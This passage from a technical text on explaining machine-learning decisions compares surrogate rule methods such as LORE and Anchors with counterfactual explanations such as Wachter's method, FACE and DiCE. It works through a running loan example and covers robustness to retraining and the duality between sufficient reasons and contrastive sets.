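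Finding the best rule set is computationally intractable, so BETA uses a search that guarantees at least about a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because most terms in the score, including agreement with the model, are a large constant minus a penalty, so even a poor rule set gets much of the maximum. The experiments are better evidence. On the health records of about 33,000 people, BETA's rules agreed with a five-layer neural network more often than rival methods' rules of the same length.

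*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea with MUSE, a method that lets the user choose the features that define the groups. For example, a doctor might want to know how a model for diagnosing depression treats smokers and non-smokers, but a general summary might never mention smoking. If the doctor chooses smoking, MUSE allows only that feature in the outer conditions and optimises the rest as before.

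### A tree for one neighbourhood

A model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near one case. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, which relies on this local simplicity to build a small decision tree for each prediction.

LORE first needs neighbours of the case *x*, and it gets them from a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution. The algorithm starts with copies of *x*. In each of ten generations it swaps feature values between some copies, replaces other values at random, and keeps the fittest results. The fitness of a candidate *z* is

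fitness(*z*) = [1 if the model gives *z* the desired output] + (1 − distance between *x* and *z*) − [1 if *z* = *x*]

LORE runs the algorithm twice, once to find neighbours with the same output as *x* and once to find neighbours with the opposite output. This produces 1,000 cases, half on each side of the model's decision boundary. LORE then fits a decision tree to the model's outputs for these cases.

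The path that *x* follows through the tree gives a rule for the actual output. To find counterfactual rules, LORE lists all paths to the opposite output and keeps those with the fewest conditions that *x* fails. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a clerk aged 22 with an income of 800 who applies for a loan. The clerk's path gives the rule "if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, the loan is denied". Four paths lead to a loan. LORE drops the two that require two changes and keeps the two that require one, either an income above 900 or a different kind of job.

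For our applicant, a tree that reproduces the loan model exactly could give the rule "if no guarantor and low income, refuse" and the counterfactual rule "if guarantor, approve". LORE would drop the path to approval that requires a high income and a clean record, because the applicant fails both of those conditions but only one in the guarantor rule.

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets (census incomes, German credit and COMPAS) and three types of model. On average, the tree gave the explained case the same output as the model 96.2% of the time. But when the researchers built inputs from the counterfactual rules and ran the model on them, its output matched the tree's prediction only 58.8% of the time. No other way of generating neighbours did better than 50.1%. A counterfactual rule from a surrogate is therefore unreliable until someone has tested it on the model.

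The researchers also conclude that local trees work better than global ones. On the German credit data, the local trees had a fidelity score of 0.988 and a single global tree 0.571. But each tree was tested on the cases it had learned from, and a neighbourhood is easier to fit than a whole dataset. A fairer comparison is the share of explained cases for which the tree and the model gave the same prediction. By that measure the gap was much smaller, with 92.5% for the local trees and 88.0% for the global one. The local trees were also shallower, which makes them easier to read.

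### Growing a single rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, do without a tree and build one rule, condition by condition. Let *f* be the model, *x* the case, *A* a rule that *x* satisfies, and *D* a distribution of altered versions of *x*. The rule has two basic properties:

- *Precision* is the probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) when we draw *z* from *D* among the cases that satisfy *A*.
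- *Coverage* is the probability that a case drawn from *D* satisfies *A*.

An *anchor* is a rule whose precision is, with high probability, at least some threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold at 0.95 and, if several rules qualify, prefer the one with the highest coverage.

The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds conditions from the case's feature values. At each step it must identify the most precise candidate rule, and every estimate of precision requires querying the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play draws a case that satisfies the rule and checks whether the model's output stays the same.

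The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on each candidate's precision. It keeps sampling the current best candidate and the other candidate with the highest upper bound, and stops when this upper bound exceeds the best candidate's lower bound by no more than a set tolerance. The full method carries ten candidates from one step to the next, because if it kept only the best one, it could not undo a bad choice.

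The table shows the precision and coverage of some rules for refusing our applicant. Replacing "low income" with "no clean record" in a rule changes neither value.

| Conditions | Precision in A | Coverage in A | Precision in B | Coverage in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | 1 | 0.675 | 1 |
| no guarantor | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| low income | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| no guarantor, low income | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.45 |

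In population A, "no guarantor" is the best single condition, but its precision of 0.75 is too low. Adding "low income" raises the precision to 1 and halves the coverage. The search then stops.

In population B, "low income" passes a threshold of 0.85 without any mention of a guarantor, and the search prefers it to the rule with two conditions because it covers more applicants. The rule is correct for 90% of applicants with a low income, but an applicant who responds to it by getting a better-paid job and changes nothing else will still be refused. Raising the threshold to 0.95 brings the guarantor back into the rule. But if 4% of applicants had guarantors instead of 10%, "low income" would have a precision of 0.96 and pass again. Precision, like a SHAP score, is an average over a reference distribution and can mislead in the same way.

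### What rules do well

A rule's conditions define where it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues compare anchors with LIME, an earlier method of theirs that fits a weighted sum of the features near one case. In one of their examples, a model classifies a sentence containing "not bad" as positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader might wrongly assume that "not" also has a positive effect in "not good". The anchor requires both "not" and "bad", so it does not apply to "not good". It also shows that the two words interact, which separate weights cannot express.

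To measure this advantage, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users applying explanations to new cases, using three datasets and three models. Users who applied anchors wherever the conditions held predicted the model's output correctly 93.4% to 99.7% of the time. Users who applied LIME's formulas to every case were right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, which was never meant to apply everywhere, but a LIME explanation doesn't state where it applies, so real readers have to guess.

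People can also check a rule against later decisions. Suppose a debt adviser hears that the lender refuses everyone with neither a guarantor nor a high income. If even one such client gets a loan, the adviser knows that the rule has exceptions. With enough such clients, the adviser could estimate the rule's precision. An attribution for one applicant does not predict the decision on the next, so the adviser could not test it this way.

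### Long, narrow and unstable rules

Rules suit models that combine conditions with "and" and "or", like our loan model, much better than models that add or compare quantities. Mullins (2023) points out in *The Shape of Explanations* that Anchors, LORE and two similar methods all return rectangles, because each rule gives a separate range for each feature it mentions. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income exceeds their debts, and both quantities are spread evenly over the same range. The boundary is a diagonal line, which a set of rectangles can only approximate with a staircase. A staircase of *k* equal steps disagrees with the model on 1/(4*k*) of applicants, so 99% fidelity takes 25 steps, even though the model makes only one comparison.

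A tree may still be the better choice when the boundary between classes is curved. *bLIMEy* (2019) compares a tree with a linear formula as local surrogates for a random forest whose two classes form interlocking crescents, and finds that the tree follows the boundary better. But Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) observe in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* that trees have to grow deep to imitate a complex model accurately, and rule sets can become too large to compare one rule with another. Their tool lets users set minimum levels of fidelity and coverage and a maximum length, and arranges the rules in a hierarchy. This makes a long list easier to explore, but not more suitable to give to an applicant.

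Single rules have the opposite problem, since they can be so narrow that they apply to hardly any other cases. In the simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, the average anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of new cases. In an example from Alibi's documentation, an anchor for wine quality has four conditions, on sulphates, acidity, alcohol and pH, and covers about 3% of the data. A well-chosen set of anchors covers more cases. For gradient-boosted trees that predict rearrest, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten anchors that the researchers selected for their joint coverage applied to about half.

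Coverage is lowest near the decision boundary, where almost any change reverses the output. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a married man whom a model places in the higher of two income groups with a probability of just 57%. The anchor for his case has nine conditions, including his country, race, age band and occupation, and a reader learns little from it except that the case was close. The researchers suggest that LIME may be more informative for such cases, provided readers don't generalise from it. Mullins's analysis also finds that coverage can be low. Under mild conditions, every case off the boundary has some rule that guarantees its output, but the rule needn't cover any minimum number of other cases.

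The Alan Turing Institute notes that Anchors must first divide continuous features into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high. Because most anchors allow some exceptions, two anchors with opposite outputs can apply to the same new case. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely and recommend warning the user if it happens and perhaps raising the required precision.

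The same method can also return different rules for the same case. For our applicant, "no guarantor and low income" and "no guarantor and no clean record" have the same precision and coverage, so chance in the sampling decides which one the method returns. An applicant who asked twice might be told about income the first time and the credit record the second.

Guidotti and colleagues measured this instability with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of features that two rules share by the number that appear in either. For our two rules, it is 1/3. They ran each method ten times on the same cases. For neural networks and support vector machines, another common type of model, the average coefficient was between 0.32 and 0.79 for Anchors and between 0.69 and 0.87 for LORE. LORE is the researchers' own method, but even its figures mean that its rules often changed from run to run.

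The explanation depends heavily on how the method generates neighbours. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) reports experiments with surrogates trained on neighbourhoods of increasing radius around a case. A larger radius gives an explanation that applies more widely, but as the radius grew, accuracy generally fell and the coefficients of linear surrogates changed. The right radius therefore depends on what the user wants. In the LORE experiments, the choice of distance measure made little difference, but the way of generating neighbours mattered a great deal. When the trees learned from the 100 nearest real cases instead of LORE's artificial ones, only 34.9% of the counterfactual inputs had the predicted effect. The local version of *ReasonX* generates its neighbours at random, so its users have good reason to check the results.

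### Rudin's argument against surrogates

Rudin argues that a surrogate that always agreed with the model could replace it, so a simpler one must be wrong on some inputs, and readers can't tell which. Rudin infers that readers who know the model only through such explanations can't fully trust the model either. Even when the outputs agree, the surrogate may use different features from the model, so matching outputs don't establish that it shows how the model reached its prediction.

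The claim that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere is correct for a surrogate that gives an output for every input, such as a global tree. A single rule applies only to cases that meet its conditions. The rule "If there is no guarantor and income is low, refuse" is simpler than the loan model and matches its output every time it applies. It could not replace the model, but only because it doesn't cover every case. This argument holds for rules without exceptions, and logic-based methods can prove that a rule has none. It doesn't hold for an anchor with a precision of 95%.

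Readers who can query the model are also less helpless than Rudin suggests. A lender can quickly check whether the surrogate and the model agree about an applicant, and withhold the explanation if they don't. An applicant who sees only the explanation can't make this check, so for them Rudin's objection holds even when the surrogate's fidelity is very high.

The point about reasons seems the most serious, because a better fit to the data does not remove it. In the earlier example, where the applicants who own a home are exactly those with a guarantor, a surrogate that copies the model but tests for home ownership instead of a guarantor has a fidelity of 100%. *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that this can be abused. The researchers adapted MUSE to prefer features that users consider relevant and to leave out those they consider problematic, such as race and gender. Because features are correlated,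 the resulting explanations could still have high fidelity.

Testing the surrogate on unusual inputs is a partial remedy, which follows from Rudin's starting point. A surrogate that agreed with the model on every possible input would depend on exactly the same features. The home-ownership surrogate seems to match the model only because nobody has tested it on unusual applicants. If an applicant has a guarantor but no home, the model approves the application and the surrogate refuses it.

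Some methods run such tests by default. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately when it makes up cases, which breaks up correlations. For tabular data, Anchors fixes the features in the rule and takes the rest from other rows. With that procedure, "does not own a home" has a precision of 0.375, the same as the empty rule, so the search does not favor it. A method that compared only real applicants would give it 0.75, the same as "no guarantor". Like marginal SHAP scores, these tests have the drawback of relying on the model's outputs for people who do not exist.

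### When a readable model can replace the black box

Rudin's positive proposal depends on whether a readable model can match the accuracy of the black box. For recidivism there is good evidence that it can. The three rules that match COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They come from CORELS, an algorithm that minimises

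(share of training cases that the rules get wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an additional rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Standard tree algorithms add conditions greedily, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS finds a list that is provably the best by this measure, and it took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

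Rudin expects similar results wherever the data are structured and the features are meaningful in themselves, as in credit or criminal justice. A readable model can even be more accurate, because people notice mistakes in the data and correct them. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought larger gains. As of 2018, Rudin had not found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, by contrast, neural networks beat directly learned trees on all four datasets. Those trees came from greedy algorithms of the kind Rudin criticises, so the result doesn't show how well the best possible tree would have performed.

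The case for readable models is harder to make for text and images. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that almost no readable system of rules suits such data, because there are so many possible features. Rudin thinks that some interpretability is possible in computer vision without losing accuracy, but does not suggest that a short list of rules would be enough. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, agree that developers should try readable models first, but add that avoiding black boxes altogether would mean missed opportunities and is probably unrealistic.

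A lender can test whether a readable model is as accurate as a black box on its own data by training both and comparing them on cases that neither has seen. If it is, a surrogate serves no purpose. The lender may still have reasons to keep the black box, since a good readable model takes time and expertise to build, and a supplier that charges for each prediction has little to gain from a model simple enough to apply by hand. Applicants and courts can't choose the model, and the most they can ask is that a rule come with its precision, its coverage and the population used to measure them.

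## The smallest change that would alter the outcome

A lender produces a counterfactual explanation without a surrogate, by searching for changes to the applicant's data that would lead the model itself to approve the application. There are usually many such changes, so the method also needs a way to choose among them. Most of the research since 2017 has been about how to choose.

### The search as an optimisation problem

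Wachter and colleagues wrote the search as a formula. Let *f* be the model, *x* the applicant's feature values, *y*′ the output the applicant wants, and *x*′ an altered set of feature values. The counterfactual is the *x*′ that minimises

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term is a loss that grows as the model's output for *x*′ gets further from the wanted output. The second is the distance between *x*′ and the real applicant. λ sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance. If λ is small, the best solution leaves the applicant almost unchanged, and the output is still wrong. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the wanted one.

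In their loan example, an income of £30,000 leads to a refusal and £45,000 to an approval. Suppose the model's score rises evenly from 0 to 1 between those incomes, and count £15,000 as one unit of distance. The formula then gives £37,500 when λ is 1, £43,500 when λ is 5 and £44,850 when λ is 50. If λ is 1/2 or less, it recommends no change at all. (Many later papers attach the weight to the distance instead, so a large λ there has the opposite effect.)

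For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

MAD*ₖ* is the *median absolute deviation* of feature *k*, which is the median of everyone's distance from the feature's median value. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on one scale and makes a change of a given size count for less in features that vary a lot between people. The sum uses absolute differences because these tend to give *sparse* answers, which change only a few features, whereas squared differences favour small changes to all of them.

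The choice of distance matters in practice. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With squared, unscaled differences, the search barely changed the exam scores, which have a wide range, and moved earlier grades to impossible values, in one case from 3.7 to −1.6. With the distance above, the same student's grades stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed.

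The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search returned fractions and negative numbers for it. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search with race fixed at each of the two values and kept the closer counterfactual. For both black students in their table, that counterfactual changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the model's prediction depended on race.

### Who sets the price of a change

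If we count changes, the best counterfactual for our loan applicant is "with a guarantor you would have been approved", at a distance of 1. If adding a guarantor instead counts as 3 and changing each of the other two features counts as 1, the best counterfactual becomes "with a high income and a clean record you would have been approved", at a distance of 2. The best counterfactual for the same model and applicant therefore depends on how we measure distance.

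Calculating the distances from the data fails in population B, where nine in ten applicants have no guarantor, so the median absolute deviation of that feature is 0 and the formula divides by zero. One workaround, used by Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, is to use the standard deviation in such cases. Adding a guarantor is then a distance of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Changing income and record is a distance of 2 each, or 4 together, so adding a guarantor is still the smaller change. If fewer than about 6.7% of applicants had guarantors, changing income and record would be smaller. Counterfactuals can therefore depend on a reference population through the distance, as Shapley values also do.

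*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) draws on Barocas and colleagues' list of four assumptions hidden in counterfactual explanations. One is that the training data show how to put different features on a common scale. This seems to me the weakest of the four. The data show how rare guarantors are, but not how hard it would be for this applicant to find one. An applicant with a willing sister can find one in an afternoon, while building a clean record may take years.

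### Realistic values and feasible routes

A small change can still be an absurd one. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of a severely disabled person who applies for life insurance and receives the advice to do more sport. Another applicant, with few skills, learns that a doubled salary would have secured a mortgage, though the salary is out of reach without better skills. FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) therefore accepts only counterfactuals that occur in the data and that the applicant could reach in small steps through other real cases. It works as follows:

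1. Treat every case in the training data as a point, and link two points if they are close together and a person could move from one to the other. The user can rule out links that would change someone's sex or lower their age.
2. Give each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by a weight that is higher where data are scarce. In their experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues used minus the logarithm of the estimated density.
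3. Select as possible targets the cases that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
4. Find the cheapest path from the applicant to any target, using a standard shortest-path algorithm.

The confidence requirement protects the applicant as well as the lender. An applicant who follows advice that leads to a low-confidence approval may get the loan and then default on it.

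We can try a simplified version on the loan data. Each step changes one feature, and its length is minus the natural logarithm of the share of applicants with the resulting profile. In population A, the route through a guarantor has length 2.08 and the route through income and record has length 4.16. In population B, where guarantors are rare, the lengths are 3.69 and 2.98 respectively, so this version recommends two changes instead of one. Scaling by the standard deviation gave the opposite answer for the same applicant in population B. Both procedures are reasonable, and the applicant would probably never learn which one the lender had used.

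FACE has practical limits. It needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases, so the experimenters in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) ran it on a sample of their data. A successor, *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), scores a path by how unlikely the feature values along it are, weighting each segment by its length. The points along a FACE path, though, are different people and not stages in one person's life, and the successor plans its path through a probability distribution estimated from the data. A path through dense data makes a change more believable, but it isn't evidence that anyone has made the change. (Whether raising one feature would bring others along with it is a causal question for a later section.)

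Restricting the search to features that people can change is simpler, and most methods allow it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, let users choose which features can change or set limits, such as a maximum income of 200,000. Without limits, their method, DiCE, can return strange results. For a single 22-year-old woman predicted to earn at most $50,000, one counterfactual is a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree.

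Such an answer is useless as advice, but it would interest an auditor because it suggests that the model's prediction depends on sex. In another of their counterfactuals, a defendant would have got bail if the defendant had been white. A lender that excludes race and sex from the search gives applicants better advice but hides the evidence of discrimination. It is sensible to run the search twice, once for the applicant with features such as race and sex held fixed, and once for the auditor with every feature allowed to change.

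### Many answers at once

Even with an agreed distance measure, several counterfactuals can be equally good. Suppose a model uses twenty yes-or-no features and approves anyone with at least ten of them. An applicant who has none could add any ten, so there are 184,756 counterfactuals of the same size. In a more realistic case, which Pawelczyk and colleagues take from Ustun and colleagues, a borrower could get credit by going from five credit cards to three, by cutting a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account. A bank that sells savings accounts might prefer to mention only the last option. Its explanation would be true, but the borrower could not tell what the bank had left out.

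Wachter and colleagues get several counterfactuals by starting the search from different random points. DiCE searches for a whole set at once and rewards it for variety. For a set of *k* counterfactuals *c*₁ to *cₖ*, it minimises

(1/*k*) Σ loss(*f*(*cᵢ*), *y*′) + (λ₁/*k*) Σ *d*(*cᵢ*, *x*) − λ₂ × det(*K*)

The first two terms are averages of the loss and the distance over the set. *K* is a table of similarities, in which the entry for *cᵢ* and *cⱼ* is 1/(1 + the distance between them). Its determinant, det(*K*), is a number that shrinks as the members of the set become more alike. For two counterfactuals a distance *d* apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², which is 0 when they are identical.

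One possible pair for our applicant is "get a guarantor" and "get a high income and a clean record". Another is "get a guarantor" and "get a guarantor and a high income". Each pair contains one answer with a single change and one with two, so the pairs are equally close to the applicant. For yes-or-no features, DiCE measures the distance between two answers as the share of features that differ. That share is 1 in the first pair and 1/3 in the second, which gives determinants of 0.75 and about 0.44. DiCE therefore ranks the first pair higher, and that pair shows the applicant both routes to approval.

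Mothilal and colleagues also changed the loss. A squared loss keeps pushing the model's output towards 1 even after it passes 0.5, the threshold for approval, which makes the recommended changes larger than necessary. Their loss falls to zero once the approval probability reaches about 73%. After the search, DiCE reduces the number of changed features by restoring slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one at a time, as long as the prediction remains an approval.

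They tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, with 500 cases from each. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid, meaning they changed the model's output, and they were more varied than those of other methods. On one loan dataset, the variety in numerical features was up to eleven times greater. The counterfactuals were also further from the original cases, because counterfactuals that must differ from each other can't all be the closest one. DiCE is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

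### What the method does well

Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual, and this is its great strength. Mothilal and colleagues call counterfactuals "always truthful" to the model because they are its direct outputs. Altmeyer and colleagues add that counterfactuals have complete fidelity by construction. Counterfactual rules from a surrogate, such as LORE's local trees, often fail on the model itself, but a direct search can test every candidate on the model and discard those that fail.

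The lender doesn't have to publish its model or explain how it works. Wachter and colleagues point out that modern networks can have more than ten million parameters, while people can keep only about seven items in mind. The lender may well use the model's internals itself, because the fastest searches for a counterfactual follow the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature). Other algorithms work for models without gradients, such as decision trees. Growing Spheres, for instance, only queries the model, at points further and further from the case, until the output changes.

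A counterfactual also points to something the applicant could do, which neither a score nor a rule does directly. A set of counterfactuals gives some idea of how the model behaves on similar cases. To test this, Mothilal and colleagues simulated a reader who sees the original case and up to ten counterfactuals, and assumes that a new case gets the same output as whichever of them it most resembles. This simulated reader predicted the model's outputs about as accurately as LIME, which fits a formula to 5,000 samples. Real readers may do worse, and a later section looks at how well they predict.

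### Changes that fool the model

Searching for counterfactuals is nearly the same as a well-known way of attacking models. An *adversarial perturbation* is a tiny change to an input, such as an image, that makes a model give a different and usually wrong answer. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that one popular attack, DeepFool, computes "a counterfactual by a different name". The attacks generally alter many pixels by amounts too small to see, and the resulting images seem to lie just outside the range of real ones. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual should be possible, and that this matters at least as much as how close it is to the original input. In 2017 they thought counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them.

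Counterfactuals for tabular data can also be unrealistic. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared three methods on an applicant with a bad payment history. Growing Spheres recommended 2.77 late payments instead of 3, an income of 2,699.92 instead of 2,700, and −0.13 property loans. A method by Ustun and colleagues recommended one fewer payment that was 30 to 59 days late and two more that were 60 to 89 days late. Pawelczyk and colleagues' own method searches only among the possible outputs of an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress real cases and reconstruct them. This method recommended no late payments and a slightly higher income.

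All three recommendations describe changes that would have reversed the model's decision, so they are equally faithful to it. The first two show that the model's decision can change for reasons no banker would accept. The bank's engineers should want to know that, but it doesn't help the applicant.

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how often a counterfactual has no support in real data. They call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case and the model's output stays the same along that path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket where the model gives the wanted output, although the pocket contains no training case correctly classified that way. To find these pockets, they sampled the space around each test case as far as the nearest correctly classified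 case of the other class.

Between 29% and 81% of the cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the data and the model. The highest figure came from data on rearrests, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. These figures measure the risk, not how often methods return unjustified counterfactuals. When Laugel and colleagues ran three methods on the cases most at risk, 63% to 100% of the results were justified, and on the rearrest data at least 94% were. I think the problem is moderate. It also depends on the model, since logistic regression has no pockets of unjustified counterfactuals.

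Justification connects the counterfactual to some real approved person but, unlike FACE, does not require that the applicant have a way to reach the counterfactual. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes changing the model instead of the search, by training it so that its counterfactuals are plausible and actionable. This is attractive for a lender that builds its own models, but it does not help anyone who must explain a model they bought.

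### When the lender retrains

An applicant may need a year to act on a counterfactual, and by then the lender may have a new model. The smallest change is especially likely to stop being enough, because it leaves the applicant barely past the decision boundary. If retraining moves the required income from £45,000 to £46,000, someone who raised their income to £45,000 is refused again.

The same problem arises even without a delay if the lender could equally well have chosen another model. Researchers call it *predictive multiplicity* when several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a second loan model ignores guarantors and approves only applicants with a high income and a clean record. In population B, it agrees with our original model on 92.5% of applicants. But the counterfactual "get a guarantor" works only under the original model, while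 "get a high income and a clean record" works under both.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on two credit datasets by generating counterfactuals for one model and submitting them to other models with similar accuracy. In almost every comparison, counterfactuals from their autoencoder worked on the other models more often than those from the two sparse methods. They also required larger changes from the applicant, because in principle the closest realistic counterfactual can't be closer than the closest counterfactual of any kind.

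The most thorough recent test is by Kostrzewa and Zięba. Each earlier method had its own robustness test, so the published scores weren't comparable. They compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones on four datasets, using neural networks, and tested every counterfactual on the same 200 changed versions of the network. These included networks retrained from a new random start or on a different sample of the data, networks with a different architecture, and networks with slightly different parameters.

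Retraining on a resampled dataset changed only 4.9% of predictions on average, and slight parameter shifts changed just 0.95%. The counterfactuals were much more fragile than one would expect from these percentages, as the table shows.

| Method | Protection against a changed model | Counterfactuals that stayed valid |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | none | breast cancer data: 50% after a new random start, 96% after slight parameter shifts |
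| APΔS | tests random small shifts in the parameters | breast cancer data: 11% after a new random start, 94% after slight parameter shifts |
| BetaRCE | tests a sample of models that the user considers possible | above 91% in every test |
| RNCE | certifies the answer for all parameter shifts within set limits | at least 95% in every test |
| RobX | requires stable outputs for inputs close to the counterfactual | at least 99.4% in every test |

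APΔS did very well against the kind of change it was designed for, but worse than the unprotected method when the model was retrained from a new random initialization. Its guarantee was correct but covered only small changes to a model's parameters, and lenders are more likely to retrain a model than to change it slightly. RNCE has a similar guarantee, but its counterfactuals also held up after retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to the way they retrained their networks, and warn that a different procedure could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting the guarantee.

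ROAR-LIME shows the danger of reintroducing surrogates. It optimises counterfactuals on a local linear approximation of the network, and on wine-quality data only 72.8% of them were valid even for the original model. Of those, 93.1% remained valid after the model changed. Reporting only the second figure would make the method look excellent.

### The price of an answer that lasts

To make counterfactuals stable, RobX adds random noise to a candidate and checks that the model still gives the wanted output with high and steady probability. If the candidate fails, RobX moves it towards a real approved case that passes. This takes the applicant further from the boundary, and in Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests the most robust method also required the largest changes on every dataset. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the same trade-off,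 in which counterfactuals move further away as the user requires more models to agree on them.

A more distant counterfactual is not always more robust. On a home-credit dataset, a stricter setting of RobX raised the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without improving robustness. Using the nearest real approved case as the counterfactual required changes about as large as the robust methods did. This approach was nearly as robust as those methods on the breast cancer data but 12 to 18 percentage points worse on the other three datasets.

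Other researchers look for one change that works across a set of models. *ElliCE* (2026) gives recommendations that are provably robust across the models nearly as accurate as the best one. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, allows the set to include different kinds of models, such as neural networks and decision trees. The user limits the total change, and the algorithm treats the search as a game. It starts by weighting all the models equally and finds the best change within the limit. It then shifts weight towards the models for which that change works least well, and repeats the search.

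Jabbari tested this on six datasets and, in many settings, found changes that all the models accepted. A larger budget usually helped, but a more diverse set of models could reduce success substantially. Sometimes no change within the budget satisfies every model. If we add a third loan model that approves only people with a guarantor, our applicant would need all three features to satisfy every model, so we could not recommend anything with a budget of two changes. It is better for the applicant to know this than to receive advice that depends on which model the lender happened to pick.

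Applicants need counterfactuals that still hold if they slightly miss the target, as well as if the model changes. In one of Wachter and colleagues' examples, an insulin level of 154.3 would have given a patient a diabetes risk score of 0.51. Nobody can hit that number exactly, and the counterfactual doesn't show whether 150 or 160 would do as well. *Interval-based* counterfactuals instead give a lower and an upper bound for each feature, which together define a region of acceptable values. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to Maragno and colleagues and test it on users in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*; a later section discusses the results. A region computed for the current model is not guaranteed to hold for a later one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) covers such regions along with guarantees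 for retrained random forests.

All these remedies improve counterfactuals as advice but can make them worse as explanations. "With an income of £45,000 you would have been approved" remains a true account of the original refusal even if the lender retrains its model the next day. The robust version might be "with an income of £55,000 you would have been approved", which is also true but doesn't show that £45,000 would have been enough. A lender can avoid the conflict by giving both figures, £45,000 to explain the decision and £55,000 for the applicant to plan by.

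## How the three forms relate: sufficient and necessary conditions

A lender could explain our applicant's refusal with the rule "no guarantor and low income, refuse" or with the counterfactual "with a guarantor you would have been approved". Different groups of researchers developed the two methods, but in their exact forms, a complete list of rules determines the complete list of counterfactuals, and vice versa. Shapley values use the same raw numbers as rules but combine them differently.

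### Two lists that determine each other

Our applicant's refusal has two *sufficient reasons*, or minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the output: {no guarantor, low income} and {no guarantor, no clean record}. Dropping any value from either set would lose the guarantee. A *contrastive set* is a minimal set of features that can change the output while the others stay fixed. The refusal also has two contrastive sets, {guarantor} and {income, record}. A contrastive set lists only features, while a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values.

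A *hitting set* for a family of sets contains at least one member of each. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa. They built on Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems.

We can check this for the applicant. To hit both {guarantor} and {income, record}, a set needs the guarantor and one of the other two features, which gives the two sufficient reasons, {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, record}. Conversely, the guarantor alone hits both sufficient reasons, and a set without it needs both income and record, which gives the two contrastive sets.

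To prove this in general, suppose we fix some feature values and leave the other features free. If the fixed features include none of the features in some contrastive set, that whole set is free and can change the output. If they hit every contrastive set, meaning they include at least one feature from each, the free features don't contain a whole one and can't change the output. Fixed values therefore guarantee the output exactly when they hit every contrastive set. Similarly, if the free features don't hit some sufficient reason, that reason stays fixed and the output can't change. If they hit every sufficient reason, the remaining fixed values don't guarantee the output, so some change to the free features will alter it.

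A single explanation of one kind therefore gives some information about every explanation of the other kind. The applicant can infer from the rule "no guarantor and low income" that any successful change must involve the guarantor or the income, so a clean record alone won't help. The counterfactual about the guarantor implies that every exact rule for this refusal mentions the missing guarantor.

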